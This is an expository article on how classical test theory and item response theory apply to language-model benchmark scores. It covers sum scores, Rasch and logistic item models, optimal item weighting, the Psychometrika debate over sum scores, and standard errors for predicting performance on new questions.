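# Adding up correct answers: what a benchmark score loses about its questions and can say about new ones

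## Benchmark scores, classical test theory and item response theory

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A person, or more often a script, marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of right answers. Schools have long graded tests this way, and psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has two main theories of what such scores mean. Classical test theory (CTT), the older of the two, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability that a particular test-taker answers a particular question correctly. Some researchers now argue that benchmarks have the same weaknesses as CTT and that IRT would fix them. To judge this argument, readers need some understanding of both theories and of the table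 of results they start from.

### The response matrix

That table is the response matrix. It has one row per model and one column per item, the psychometric word for a single question or task. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. An invented example with four models and six items is enough for most purposes.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Sum score | Accuracy |
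|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17% |
| Proportion correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |

Adding along a row gives the sum score, and dividing that by the number of items gives the accuracy, the figure shown on a leaderboard. Averaging down a column gives the proportion of models that got the item right, which is a crude measure of its difficulty. Every model got item 1 right, and only one got item 4 right. Real matrices are far larger. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in which 4,416 models each answered 21,176 questions. Taking one average per model reduces about 93 million cells to 4,416 numbers.

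Models B and C both score 50%, but C failed item 3, which half the models got right, and solved item 6, which even the leading model got wrong. Averaging their answers hides this difference. Whether the difference should count depends on what we take a score to be.

### Classical test theory

CTT starts from one equation, X = T + E, where X is the score a test-taker gets, T is the true score and E is the error. Only X is observable, so the equation is useless without further assumptions. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, list three: errors average zero across test-takers, errors are uncorrelated with true scores, and errors on parallel tests are uncorrelated with each other. Two tests are parallel if they cover the same content, give every test-taker the same true score and have errors of the same size. The true score is therefore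 the average a test-taker would get over many parallel tests.

The true score can also be understood as an average over repetitions of the same test. People remember the questions, so the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed imagining that the test-taker is brainwashed between sittings. A language model doesn't need this, because each new session can start from the same state. But a model set to pick its most probable output at every step will often give identical answers at every sitting, as Truong and Koyejo point out, and then repetition produces no error. The choice of items can still vary, so for such a model the error term is useful only if the six items represent a larger set from which the benchmark's developers might have drawn six others.

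The central quantity in CTT is reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

reliability = variance(T) / variance(X) = 1 − variance(E) / variance(X)

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody observes T. A statistic called coefficient alpha, which needs only the response matrix, supplies a lower bound as long as the errors on different items are uncorrelated. For a test of J items,

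alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the sum scores).

In the example the item variances add up to 1.0 and the variance of the sum scores is 2.0, so alpha is 6/5 × 1/2, or 0.6. Rearranging the formula for reliability gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of E:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of X × √(1 − reliability).

With a standard deviation of 1.41 items and a reliability of 0.6, the standard error of measurement is 0.89 of an item, or about 15 percentage points of accuracy. Four models are far too few for a serious estimate. Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. If the errors stay the same size, a benchmark is less reliable among near-equals at the top of a leaderboard than among models of very mixed quality, because the true scores of near-equals vary less.

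CTT also has two statistics for single items. The first is the proportion correct, shown in the bottom row of the table, and the second is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on an item and the sum score. Items 4 and 6 have the same proportion correct, 0.25, but their item-total correlations are 0.82 and 0. (Leaving the item out of the total, so that it isn't partly correlated with itself, gives 0.66 and −0.29.) Success on item 4 identifies the strongest model, while success on item 6 goes, if anything, with doing worse on the other items. Psychometricians use the term discrimination for how well an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and these two items show that it is distinct from difficulty.

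All these numbers depend on which models took the test. Items 4 and 6 are equally difficult in the table, but without model A, the proportion correct falls to zero on item 4 and rises to a third on item 6. The models' scores likewise depend on the items. Without items 4 and 5, the leader loses its lead, and models A, B and C all have three right out of four. Hambleton and Jones consider this double dependence the main limitation of CTT. In *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison*, Mattos, Ruud and colleagues (2021) make it their first objection to using CTT for benchmarks, because the theory confounds the performance of what is being tested with the items used to test it.

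### Item response theory

The psychometrician Frederic Lord drew a distinction in the early 1950s that leads to the other theory. A student's true score is lower on a hard test than on an easy one, yet the student is no less able on the day of the hard test. IRT therefore introduces ability, written θ (theta), as a quantity separate from any score, and places it on the same scale as the difficulty of the items, written b. In the simplest version, the Rasch model or one-parameter logistic model (1PL), only the distance between the two matters:

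P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, for items that even a very weak test-taker will sometimes get right by guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Many texts also multiply a by 1.7, which keeps the logistic curve within 0.01 of the normal curve that earlier models used. Discriminations from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

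The next table shows one item of difficulty 1 under the three models. Its discrimination is 2 in the 2PL and 3PL columns, and the 3PL column also has a floor of 0.25, as for a question with four options.

| Ability θ | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the 2PL column, a test-taker two units below the item's difficulty almost never succeeds. The chance of success is about one in eight at one unit below the difficulty, one half at the difficulty itself, and about seven in eight at one unit above. Most of the change falls between abilities 0 and 2, so the item is good at telling apart test-takers in that range and nearly useless for telling apart two whose abilities are both below −1. In the Rasch column, the chance of success rises more gradually. In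 the 3PL column, the chance of success at θ = b is (1 + c)/2, here 0.63, instead of one half.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Analysts usually set both from the group whose answers they used, so that an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average. Item difficulty is measured on the same scale, so test-takers can be compared directly with items. Mattos and colleagues fitted a 2PL model to the results of 13 optimisation algorithms on 24 standard test functions. Most of the functions had difficulties between 0 and 5, while the best algorithm had an ability of about 0.3, so the suite was mostly too hard for these algorithms.

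Estimating an ability also requires assuming local independence, meaning that once ability is fixed, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. The probability of a whole row of answers is then the product of the probabilities of each answer. Suppose a model faces three Rasch items with difficulties 0, 1 and 2, and gets the first two right and the last wrong. That pattern has probability 0.12 if the model's ability is 0, 0.27 if it is 1, 0.32 if it is 2 and 0.23 if it is 3. The probability is highest at an ability of about 1.8, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Calibration similarly uses the columns of the matrix to find the item properties that best account for the answers of many test-takers.

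A test-taker's true score on any set of calibrated items is their expected score, which is the sum of the probabilities on the items' curves at the test-taker's ability. At ability 1, the three items just mentioned give 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27, or 1.5 right out of three. Three items with difficulties 1, 2 and 3 give only 0.9. This illustrates Lord's point that the true score changes with the items even when ability stays the same.

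These advantages depend on stronger assumptions. The models above assume that a single ability lies behind success on every item, that local independence holds, and that the curves have the stated shape. Hambleton and Jones call IRT models "strong" and most CTT models "weak", meaning that real data satisfy the weak ones more easily. The shape of the curves is partly a convention. As the chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* explains, one may choose any rising curve for any one item and let it define the ability scale. The curves for the other items must then fit that scale, so the data can show the model to be wrong.

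CTT goes back to the work of Charles Spearman in 1904, and *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), by Lord and Melvin Novick, gave it its standard form. IRT developed from a 1952 monograph by Lord, technical reports on logistic models by the statistician Allan Birnbaum in 1957 and 1958, and a 1960 book by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Lord and Novick's book also contains Birnbaum's chapters, including *Some Latent Trait Models*.

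The two theories are less opposed than they are usually presented. Lord wrote in 1980 that nothing in his book on IRT contradicted the assumptions or basic conclusions of CTT. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) complain in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that much of psychometrics has ignored this remark.

### The charge against benchmark scores

People who build benchmarks rarely invoke CTT. They divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions, and the theoretical label comes from their critics. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that most AI evaluations assume CTT without saying so. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, says more cautiously that benchmarking "superficially resembles" CTT, in that both assemble items and average the results. The more cautious claim seems better, because a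 tester who took CTT seriously would report a reliability and a standard error, and would check the item-total correlations before trusting the total. Truong and Koyejo observe that benchmark designers often work without any formal notion of reliability. Reporting only accuracy therefore omits much of CTT and all of IRT.

Nor does CTT require that every item count the same. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, write the general form of a test score as a weighted sum,

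Y = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₚXₚ,

in which the ordinary sum score is the case where every weight is 1. Counting item 3 double in the first table would break the tie between B and C in B's favour, and CTT would have a reliability for the new total just as it had for the old one. Sijtsma and colleagues push the point to an extreme. As far as the mathematics of CTT goes, one may add up a person's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score, and the theorems about reliability still apply. Such a total would be silly, but CTT does not rule it out, because it is a theory of error and is silent on what a test should contain. Equal weighting is a habit of practice and no theorem of the theory.

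The label settles little, so the three complaints have to be judged on their merits. First, an average counts every item equally, so a correct answer to item 6 earns as much as a correct answer to item 4. Second, an average describes how a model did on the items it has already answered and cannot predict how it will do on new ones. Third, one model's results cannot show how hard each item is, because its row of the matrix holds only a single 1 or 0 for each.

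Critics of counting every item equally tend to treat difficulty and discrimination as one issue. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Position* that solving a hard item is not the same achievement as solving an easy one, which is a point about difficulty. They also object that benchmarks contain mislabelled items on which weaker models do better than stronger ones, which is a point about discrimination. A reader can accept either point without the other, and giving extra credit for hard items is a different scoring rule from giving it for discriminating items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also groups the two, recommending ability estimates over average scores because the estimates adjust for difficulty and discrimination.

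The word "unseen" in the complaint about prediction is just as ambiguous. Whether an item is unseen depends on which models have answered it so far and how closely it resembles the items in the matrix. Training data is irrelevant, because a model may have read a question in training and still never have answered it in a test.

Suppose a new model, E, has taken only items 1 to 5. Four other models have answered item 6, so an analyst can estimate its difficulty and discrimination from their answers. An item with these estimates is called a *calibrated item*. With IRT, the analyst can estimate E's ability from the five items it took, then read E's chance of answering item 6 correctly off that item's curve. Even without IRT, the analyst can see from the column average that most models get item 6 wrong.

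Suppose someone writes a seventh question in the style of the other six, a *new item of the same kind*. No model has answered it, so the matrix has no column for it and there are no values of b and a to put into the IRT formulas. Its properties have to be inferred from something else, such as its wording or the assumption that it is a typical draw from the same pool of questions as the rest.

Success on a *new item of another kind* is harder still to predict. If the six items were school algebra and the new one asks for a repair to a large computer program, the new item's difficulty is unknown, and success on it may not depend on the same ability as success on the algebra.

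## Mathematics: when equal weighting loses information

Whether a plain average loses information about ability depends on how the chance of success on each item changes with ability, and the three IRT models differ on this. Each model gives the probability of a whole row of answers at a given ability. If the part of that probability that involves both the answers and ability depends on the answers only through the number correct, equal weighting loses no information about ability.

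### The Rasch model

Let y be the result on an item, 1 or 0, and let S be the sum score. The Rasch probability of either result is exp(y(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(θ − b)). Local independence lets us multiply over the items, which gives

P(row of answers) = exp(θS) × exp(−Σ yb) / Π (1 + exp(θ − b)),

where Σ adds over the items and Π multiplies over them. The denominator contains no answers, so it is the same for every row. The factor exp(−Σ yb) depends on which items the test-taker got right, but it contains no θ. Answers and ability meet only in exp(θS), and there the answers appear only as their sum.

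The ratio between the probabilities of two rows with the same sum score therefore does not depend on ability. This makes S a sufficient statistic, meaning that once S is known, the rest of the row gives no further information about θ. Truong and Koyejo set out this proof and conclude that accuracy is an appropriate summary of a benchmark that fits the Rasch model. Conversely, Sijtsma and colleagues recount that the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model from the requirement that the sum score be sufficient, together with the assumptions of a single ability, local independence and smoothly rising curves.

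The three Rasch items have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. There are three ways to get two of them right, and the table gives the probability of each at four abilities.

| Right answers on the items of difficulty | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.226 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Each row is 0.37 times the row above it, in every column. Among test-takers who solve two of the three items, failing only the easiest is unusual, but equally unusual at every ability. All three rows peak at an ability of about 1.8, so all three test-takers get the same estimate. Solving the hardest item is good evidence of high ability. But if two test-takers have the same total and one solved a harder item, that one must also have failed an easier item, and under the Rasch model the failure lowers the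 estimate by exactly as much as the success raises it.

### A general rule for the best weights

Now suppose a tester gives each item a weight w and adds up the weights of the right answers. Good weights make this total rise steeply with ability and vary little by chance. If P is the chance of success on an item at ability θ and P′ is the slope of its curve there, the total rises at the rate Σ wP′, and its chance variance is Σ w²P(1 − P). The ratio

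(Σ wP′)² / Σ w²P(1 − P)

measures how well the total separates abilities close to θ. It reaches its maximum when each weight is proportional to

w = P′ / (P(1 − P)).

Psychometricians call these the locally best weights because they are best near one particular ability. Maximum likelihood uses them too. Its estimate is the ability at which Σ w(y − P) = 0, meaning that the test-taker's weighted total equals the expected weighted total. Working out the slope for each IRT model gives the weights.

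| IRT model | Slope P′ | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | P(1 − P) | 1 |
| 2PL | aP(1 − P) | a |
| 3PL | a(P − c)(1 − P) / (1 − c) | a(P − c) / ((1 − c)P) |

The ratio also measures how much information the wrong weights lose. Under the Rasch model, giving extra credit for harder items adds noise. Suppose the three Rasch items carry weights of 1, 2 and 3, with harder items weighted more. At an ability of 1, the weighted total keeps only 87% of the information in the answers, a loss equivalent to discarding about one item in eight.

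### The 2PL and the weight of discrimination

Under the 2PL the same factoring gives

P(row of answers) = exp(θ Σ ay) × exp(−Σ aby) / Π (1 + exp(a(θ − b))).

The sufficient statistic is now Σ ay, the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. An item should get more weight the more sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. Difficulty still appears in a factor without θ, so it doesn't affect the item's weight.

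A hypothetical test has four items, all of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Model F gets the first two right and the last two wrong. Model G does the reverse. Model H gets only the first item right.

| | Right answers | Sum score | Σ ay | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | Items 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.5 | +0.88 |
| Model H | Item 1 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.15 |
| Model G | Items 3 and 4 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.88 |

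F and G tie at 50% on a leaderboard, but their estimates differ by 1.76 units. H scores half as much as G but has a higher estimate. Unequal discrimination can therefore reverse the order that accuracy gives, as well as break ties. Differences in difficulty don't cause this, because all four items are equally hard. Changing the difficulties to any other values would change the three estimates but not their order, since a larger Σ ay always gives a larger estimate.

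The example is extreme, and the size of the loss depends on how much discriminations vary. When all the items have a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability, the share of information that an equally weighted total keeps has a simple form:

share kept = (mean of a)² / (mean of a²).

For the four items, equal weighting keeps a 0.75 share of the information. The share is 0.92 if discriminations spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.83 if they spread evenly between 0.25 and 2. At 0.83, a tester using equal weights needs about 20% more items to reach the same precision. This loss matters on a test of 20 items but is modest on a benchmark of several thousand. How widely discriminations vary in language-model benchmarks has to be measured from data.

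Items with negative discrimination do much more damage. *Dichotomous IRT Models* (2025), a teaching module, notes that discrimination can be negative, although typical values for multiple-choice items are near 2. An item with a wrong answer key can easily have a negative value, because stronger test-takers are more likely to disagree with the key. Suppose 19 items in 20 have a discrimination of 1 and the remaining one has −1. The equally weighted total then keeps only 81% of the information, less than it keeps when discriminations are spread evenly from 0.25 to 2. Deleting the negative items and adding up the rest raises the share to 95%. For a benchmark with bad answer keys, finding and removing the bad items therefore achieves most of the gain from optimal weights.

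### The 3PL and lucky guesses

For an item with discrimination a and guessing floor c, the best weight is a(P − c) / ((1 − c)P), which depends on difficulty through P, the probability of a correct answer. If a and c are held fixed, harder items get less weight, contrary to the intuition that they deserve extra credit.

The formula is easier to understand if we assume that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Suppose a = 1 and each question has four options, so c = 0.25. On items well below the test-taker's ability, where the chance of knowing the answer is 0.95, the test-taker would know 950 answers in 1,000 attempts and guess about 12 more correctly, so 99% of the right answers would reflect knowledge. On items far above the test-taker's ability, where that chance is 0.10, 1,000 attempts would produce 100 known answers and 225 lucky guesses, so only 31% of the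 right answers would reflect knowledge. The best weights are these proportions, 0.99 and 0.31. A right answer on the hard item counts for less than a third as much because it is probably a guess.

For a stronger test-taker whose ability equals the hard item's difficulty, the weight of the same right answer rises to 0.80. The weights therefore depend on ability, which the test is meant to measure, so 3PL questions have no fixed weights. Software instead chooses the ability that makes the whole row of answers most probable. When a guess is very unlikely to be right, as when a model must write a working program or produce a number, c is near zero and the weight is close to a.

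Guessing is only one interpretation of the floor. Lord observed in 1974 that estimated floors often fall below the rate of blind guessing, probably because weak test-takers choose wrong options that look attractive. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) proves that when all discriminations are equal, as they are in this example, the answers alone cannot determine the abilities, difficulties and floors. In its second case, researchers fit different versions of the 3PL to the same test, and one concludes that the students guess while another concludes that they do not. The value of 0.25 above comes from the number of options, and a tester with only the response matrix could not have recovered it.

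### Should hard questions count more?

None of the three IRT models gives an item extra weight for being hard, and the 3PL even discounts right answers on items far above the test-taker's ability. Zhuang and colleagues are right that an average ignores the difference between solving a hard item and solving an easy one. Their complaint suggests giving hard items more weight, but IRT doesn't support this when every model answers the same items. If a benchmark's hardest items are also its most discriminating, they will get more weight, but only because they discriminate well. A tester may still think, as a prize committee might, that solving a hard problem is worth more, but that is a value judgement, and the tester should say so and choose the weights openly.

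Difficulty matters when models answer different items. On the Rasch items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, two right out of three gave an estimated ability of 1.8. On items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, the same accuracy gives 2.8. The items still carry equal weights within each test, but the conversion from sum score to ability changes because the expected score depends on difficulty. This applies to adaptive tests, which choose each item based on earlier answers, and to comparisons between an old version of a benchmark and a harder new one.

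Difficulty also determines how much we can learn about a particular model from an item. A Rasch item's information is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when its difficulty equals the model's ability and about 0.05 when the two are three units apart. An item three units too hard is as uninformative as one three units too easy. A benchmark for strong models therefore needs hard items, but those items don't need extra weight in the score.

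### The ordering property

Sijtsma and colleagues, defending the sum score in the journal *Psychometrika*, show that it can be justified even when the Rasch model does not hold. Truong and Koyejo write that totals are justified only if that model holds, which would rule out totals on nearly every benchmark, since real data seldom fit it closely. The main argument of Sijtsma and colleagues rests on a 1988 proof by D. A. Grayson. The proof covers items scored right or wrong, and it assumes a single ability, local independence, and a probability of answering each item correctly that never falls as ability rises. Under these conditions, for any ability threshold, the proportion of test-takers above it is at least as high among those with a larger sum score as among those with a smaller one. The 2PL and the 3PL both meet these conditions, as do many models that give no formula for the probability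 of a correct answer.

The four-item example shows how this can be true even though H, with one right answer, ranks above G, with two. Suppose half the models in a population have an ability of +1, half have an ability of −1, and all of them take that test.

| Sum score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion with ability +1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The proportion of strong models rises with every point, as the proof requires, but it varies widely among models with the same score. Of the models with two right answers, those that got items 1 and 2 right have a 92% chance of being strong, while those that got items 3 and 4 right have an 8% chance. A model that got only item 1 right has a 38% chance, which is higher than the 8% despite its lower score. The sum score can therefore rank individual models wrongly even though it orders the score groups correctly.

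The guarantee gets stronger with more items. Sijtsma and colleagues draw on a 1990 theorem by William Stout, which allows the curves of individual items to fall in places as long as the average curve rises steadily. As the number of items grows, a test-taker's percentile rank on the sum score approaches their percentile rank on ability. A few bad answer keys therefore don't ruin the ordering on a very long test, although they slow the approach. Both results concern only order and don't establish how many items a tester needs to tell two near-equal models apart.

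Sijtsma and colleagues also point out that the case for optimal weights usually assumes the item curves are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. They simulated answers from known abilities and compared how well the sum score and a fitted 2PL estimate correlated with those abilities. With 500 test-takers, 10 items and discriminations between 0.5 and 1.5, the correlation was 0.792 for the sum score and 0.788 for the 2PL estimate. With discriminations between 0.25 and 2, it was 0.783 for the sum score and 0.792 for the 2PL estimate. When they generated answers from curves that the 2PL cannot reproduce, with 1,000 test-takers and 40 items, the sum score did much better, at 0.963 against 0.896. They say they were looking for cases that favoured the sum score, so how often it did better means little. But the first two results fit the algebra, because perfect weights would add about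 8% to the information in the narrower range, and errors in estimating ten discriminations can easily cancel that gain.

Their remaining, practical argument is that a sum score is ultimately justified by predicting things people care about, such as success in a job or in therapy.

### The replies in Psychometrika

McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but disputes how widely it applies. He objects that most psychological questionnaires use graded answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", for which the ordering holds only approximately. This matters little for benchmarks, where answers are usually right or wrong. He also objects that the ordering breaks down quickly when the items depend on several abilities, as they may well do in a benchmark that mixes algebra, law and programming.

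McNeish also stresses that the theorem concerns averages over groups, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. He cites a meta-analysis by Morgan-López and colleagues of 25 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, in which diagnoses based on sum scores agreed with the patient's actual diagnosis in 73% of cases, compared with 93% for a more elaborate scoring model. The difference is poor evidence about weighting alone, because that kind of model also lets the properties of each item vary with the characteristics of the patient. His example from McClure and colleagues has the same limitation. When they predicted suicidal thoughts from a depression questionnaire, the total explained 20% of the variance and the separate items explained 38%, but the weights were chosen to predict an outside outcome. Such weights need not resemble the ones that best measure depression, just as the weights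 that best predict a model's usefulness to programmers need not be those that best measure its ability.

His point about spacing applies here too. An ordering is enough for ranking, but people also use scores to measure change. On a set of Rasch items of equal difficulty, going from 50% to 60% correct requires a rise of 0.4 in ability, while going from 85% to 95% requires a rise of 1.2. A chart of benchmark accuracy can therefore flatten near the top while ability keeps rising at a constant rate. Stretching the scale fixes this without changing the weights, because models with the same sum score still get the same ability estimate.

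Robert Mislevy's reply, *Are Sum Scores a Great Accomplishment of Psychometrics or Intuitive Test Theory?*, is more dismissive. He places the sum score in what he calls intuitive test theory, a set of everyday ideas about testing that serve well enough for a first impression. People share the feeling that more good things are better, he writes, with "apes, frogs, and guppies". He worries that researchers who are experts in their own fields rely on these ideas alone, and that their work suffers as a result. McNeish similarly worries that praise for the sum score will encourage people who add up answers without checking anything.

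In their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom agree that researchers should often first show that an IRT model fits the data. But they distinguish using the model from using its scores, since a good fit can justify reporting the plain total, which people understand and can check. They also argue that weighted scores raise a fairness problem, because examinees do not know in advance which items will count most. If testers told them, examinees would prepare differently and the weights would no longer be right. Developers who train models to do well on a leaderboard could respond to published weights in much the same way.

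The rejoinder also defends coarse scores. Measurement error usually makes adjacent sum scores indistinguishable, and most decisions based on psychological tests sort people into two or three categories, so finer scores would add little. This argument is weaker for leaderboards, whose readers often want to know which of several near-equal models is best. Sijtsma and colleagues also limit their defence to a fixed test that everybody takes in full. They recommend IRT when people take different versions or a computer picks the items for each person, so the two sides largely agree on this central point.

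### Equal weights against fitted weights

An earlier exchange concerned factor analysis, a relative of IRT that models each item score as a weighted sum of one or more hidden variables, plus error. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that adding up items assumes a very strict model of this kind, in which every item reflects the hidden variable equally strongly and has the same amount of error. They used six scores from a classic study of 301 pupils' cognitive abilities to compare the plain total with scores from a model whose weights were estimated from the data. The plain total accounted for only 76% of the variance in the weighted scores, and pupils with the same total could get quite different weighted scores.

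Widaman and Revelle objected to both McNeish and Wolf's logic and their example. A strict model with equal weights is one case where a total works well, but using a total does not commit anyone to that model. In the example, three of the six scores came from verbal tests and three from tests of speed, and a model with a single hidden variable fitted them very badly. That model's weights made the weighted score almost purely a measure of verbal ability. When they treated the two abilities separately, the plain total and the weighted score correlated at 0.9999 for the verbal tests and at 0.970 for the speed tests. Most of the gap that McNeish and Wolf had found came from combining two abilities into one score.

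The example is a warning for anyone fitting weights to a mixed benchmark. If most items test algebra and a few test programming, a model with a single ability will tend to estimate high discriminations for algebra and low ones for programming. The weighted score then reflects algebra even more than an equally weighted score would. This is a statistical improvement because the score measures the dominant ability more precisely, but someone who included the programming items on purpose may not want them to count for less.

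Widaman and Revelle also noted that fitted weights change from sample to sample, while equal weights stay the same and keep studies comparable. If a leaderboard refitted its weights whenever new models arrived, old models' scores would change even though those models had answered no new questions. Widaman and Revelle (2024), in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, added that results based on sum scores held up better in independent samples, at least when the samples were of moderate size. Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues (2025), in *The Sum Score Model*, describe how to specify and formally test an equally weighted total within structural equation modelling, the family of methods that includes factor analysis.

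Doubts about whether fitted weights are worth the trouble are much older. In 1976 the statistician Howard Wainer showed that replacing a regression equation's fitted coefficients with +1, 0 or −1 loses little accuracy, once the predictors are on a common scale. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that such crude equations often predict about as well as fitted ones, provided that the predictors are sensible and each has the right sign. These are substantial conditions, and an item with a reversed answer key violates the second because its sign is wrong.

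According to McNeish, Wainer's result also assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated and that the true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Equal weights then keep about 92% of the variance that the best weights would explain. The figure is the same for discriminations between 0.5 and 1.5, because the largest value is again three times the smallest and the loss depends only on relative spread. Pruzek and Frederick objected in 1978 that these assumptions do not carry over easily to measurement, where the items are correlated by design and each has its own share of variance to explain. They gave examples in which equal weights lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Equal weights are therefore robust when the best weights all have the same sign and differ by a moderate factor.

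### Dropping misfitting items or modelling them

If discriminations differ, one can change the scoring or the test. Psychometricians have argued for decades over which to change. Followers of Rasch prefer to change the test, because they treat the Rasch model as a standard that items must meet. Most other users of IRT treat it as a description that may be wrong, and when it is, they switch to the 2PL or the 3PL.

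The Rasch school's main argument is that a comparison between two models should not depend on the item. If two models have abilities of 1 and 0, then under the Rasch model the stronger one's odds of success are 2.7 times the weaker one's on every item, whatever its difficulty. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Under the 2PL, the stronger model's odds are 7.4 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 2 but only 1.6 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. Which item is harder can also depend on the model. In the four-item test, item 1 is easier than item 3 for a model of ability 1, whose chances of success are 0.88 and 0.62, but harder for a model of ability −1, whose chances are 0.12 and 0.38.

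Benjamin Wright, the leading American advocate of the Rasch model, accepted unequal weights if the tester sets them instead of estimating them, and then checks whether the weighted data fit (*Rasch Dichotomous Model vs Birnbaum 3-PL Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, 1992). He objected more strongly to guessing floors, because the 3PL imposes a guessing parameter on everyone who takes an item, including those who never guess (*A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, 1995). He preferred to fit the Rasch model, look for test-takers with improbable successes on hard items, and deal with those few individually. His proposal suits a benchmark in which one model guesses when it is unsure and another declines to answer, since a single floor for the item describes neither model.

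As Truong and Koyejo present it, the general school replies that no real data fit the Rasch model perfectly and that discarding items discards information. Truong and Koyejo themselves favor testing the fit and using the simpler Rasch model where it is adequate. One test they describe, by the Danish statistician Erling Andersen, splits the test-takers into high and low scorers and estimates the item difficulties separately in each group. If the Rasch model holds, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from sampling error. Items 1 and 3 above would fail such a test.

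For benchmarks, the choice also depends on what the items are for. The rejoinder in *Psychometrika* distinguishes measuring a psychological attribute from educational testing, where the question is whether the items represent a pool of possible items, such as problems in the arithmetic of fractions. Deleting an item that fits badly makes sense when its only purpose is to measure one ability. But if a benchmark is meant to represent the bugs that programmers meet, deleting a misfitting bug makes the sample less representative. Low discrimination is no reason to count a bug less, either. Someone estimating the share of such bugs a model can fix should count each sampled bug once, even if the 2PL fits the results perfectly.

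## Mathematics: what an average score predicts about new questions

A model's average score is a sound basis for predicting its average on new questions, as long as they are random draws from the same pool as the old ones. Anyone who tests a model on 100 sampled bugs and reports the share it fixed is already making this kind of prediction about the bugs outside the sample. The complaint that an average cannot predict results on new questions is therefore too broad. However, when used to predict success on a single question, the average gives the same number for every question.

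For example, a model of ability 1 takes a benchmark of 100 Rasch items. Fifty have a difficulty of −1, and the model has a 0.881 chance of answering each correctly. The other fifty have a difficulty of 1, and the chance is 0.5. The expected score is the average of the two chances, 69%.

### A new set from the same pool

Suppose the 100 items are a random sample from a large pool, half of it at difficulty −1 and half at difficulty 1. The model would average 69% over the whole pool, and 69% is also its expected score on any other random set from that pool. This forecast doesn't require IRT or the difficulty of a single item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds a statistical treatment of benchmark scores on the same supposition, that the questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. For items scored 1 or 0, the standard error of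 a score s on n items is then

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n).

For 69% on 100 items this comes to 4.6 percentage points. The quantity s(1 − s) has two parts. With P as the chance of success on an item,

s(1 − s) = mean of P(1 − P) + variance of P,

or, in the example, 0.214 = 0.177 + 0.036, give or take rounding. The first part is luck in answering, since a model with a 0.5 chance on an item may get it right today and wrong tomorrow. The second part is luck in the draw, since another random set might contain 55 easy items instead of 50.

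If the tester gives the model the same 100 items again, the draw of items is fixed, and the standard error is √(0.177/100), or 4.2 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula gives the error for generalized accuracy, so its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

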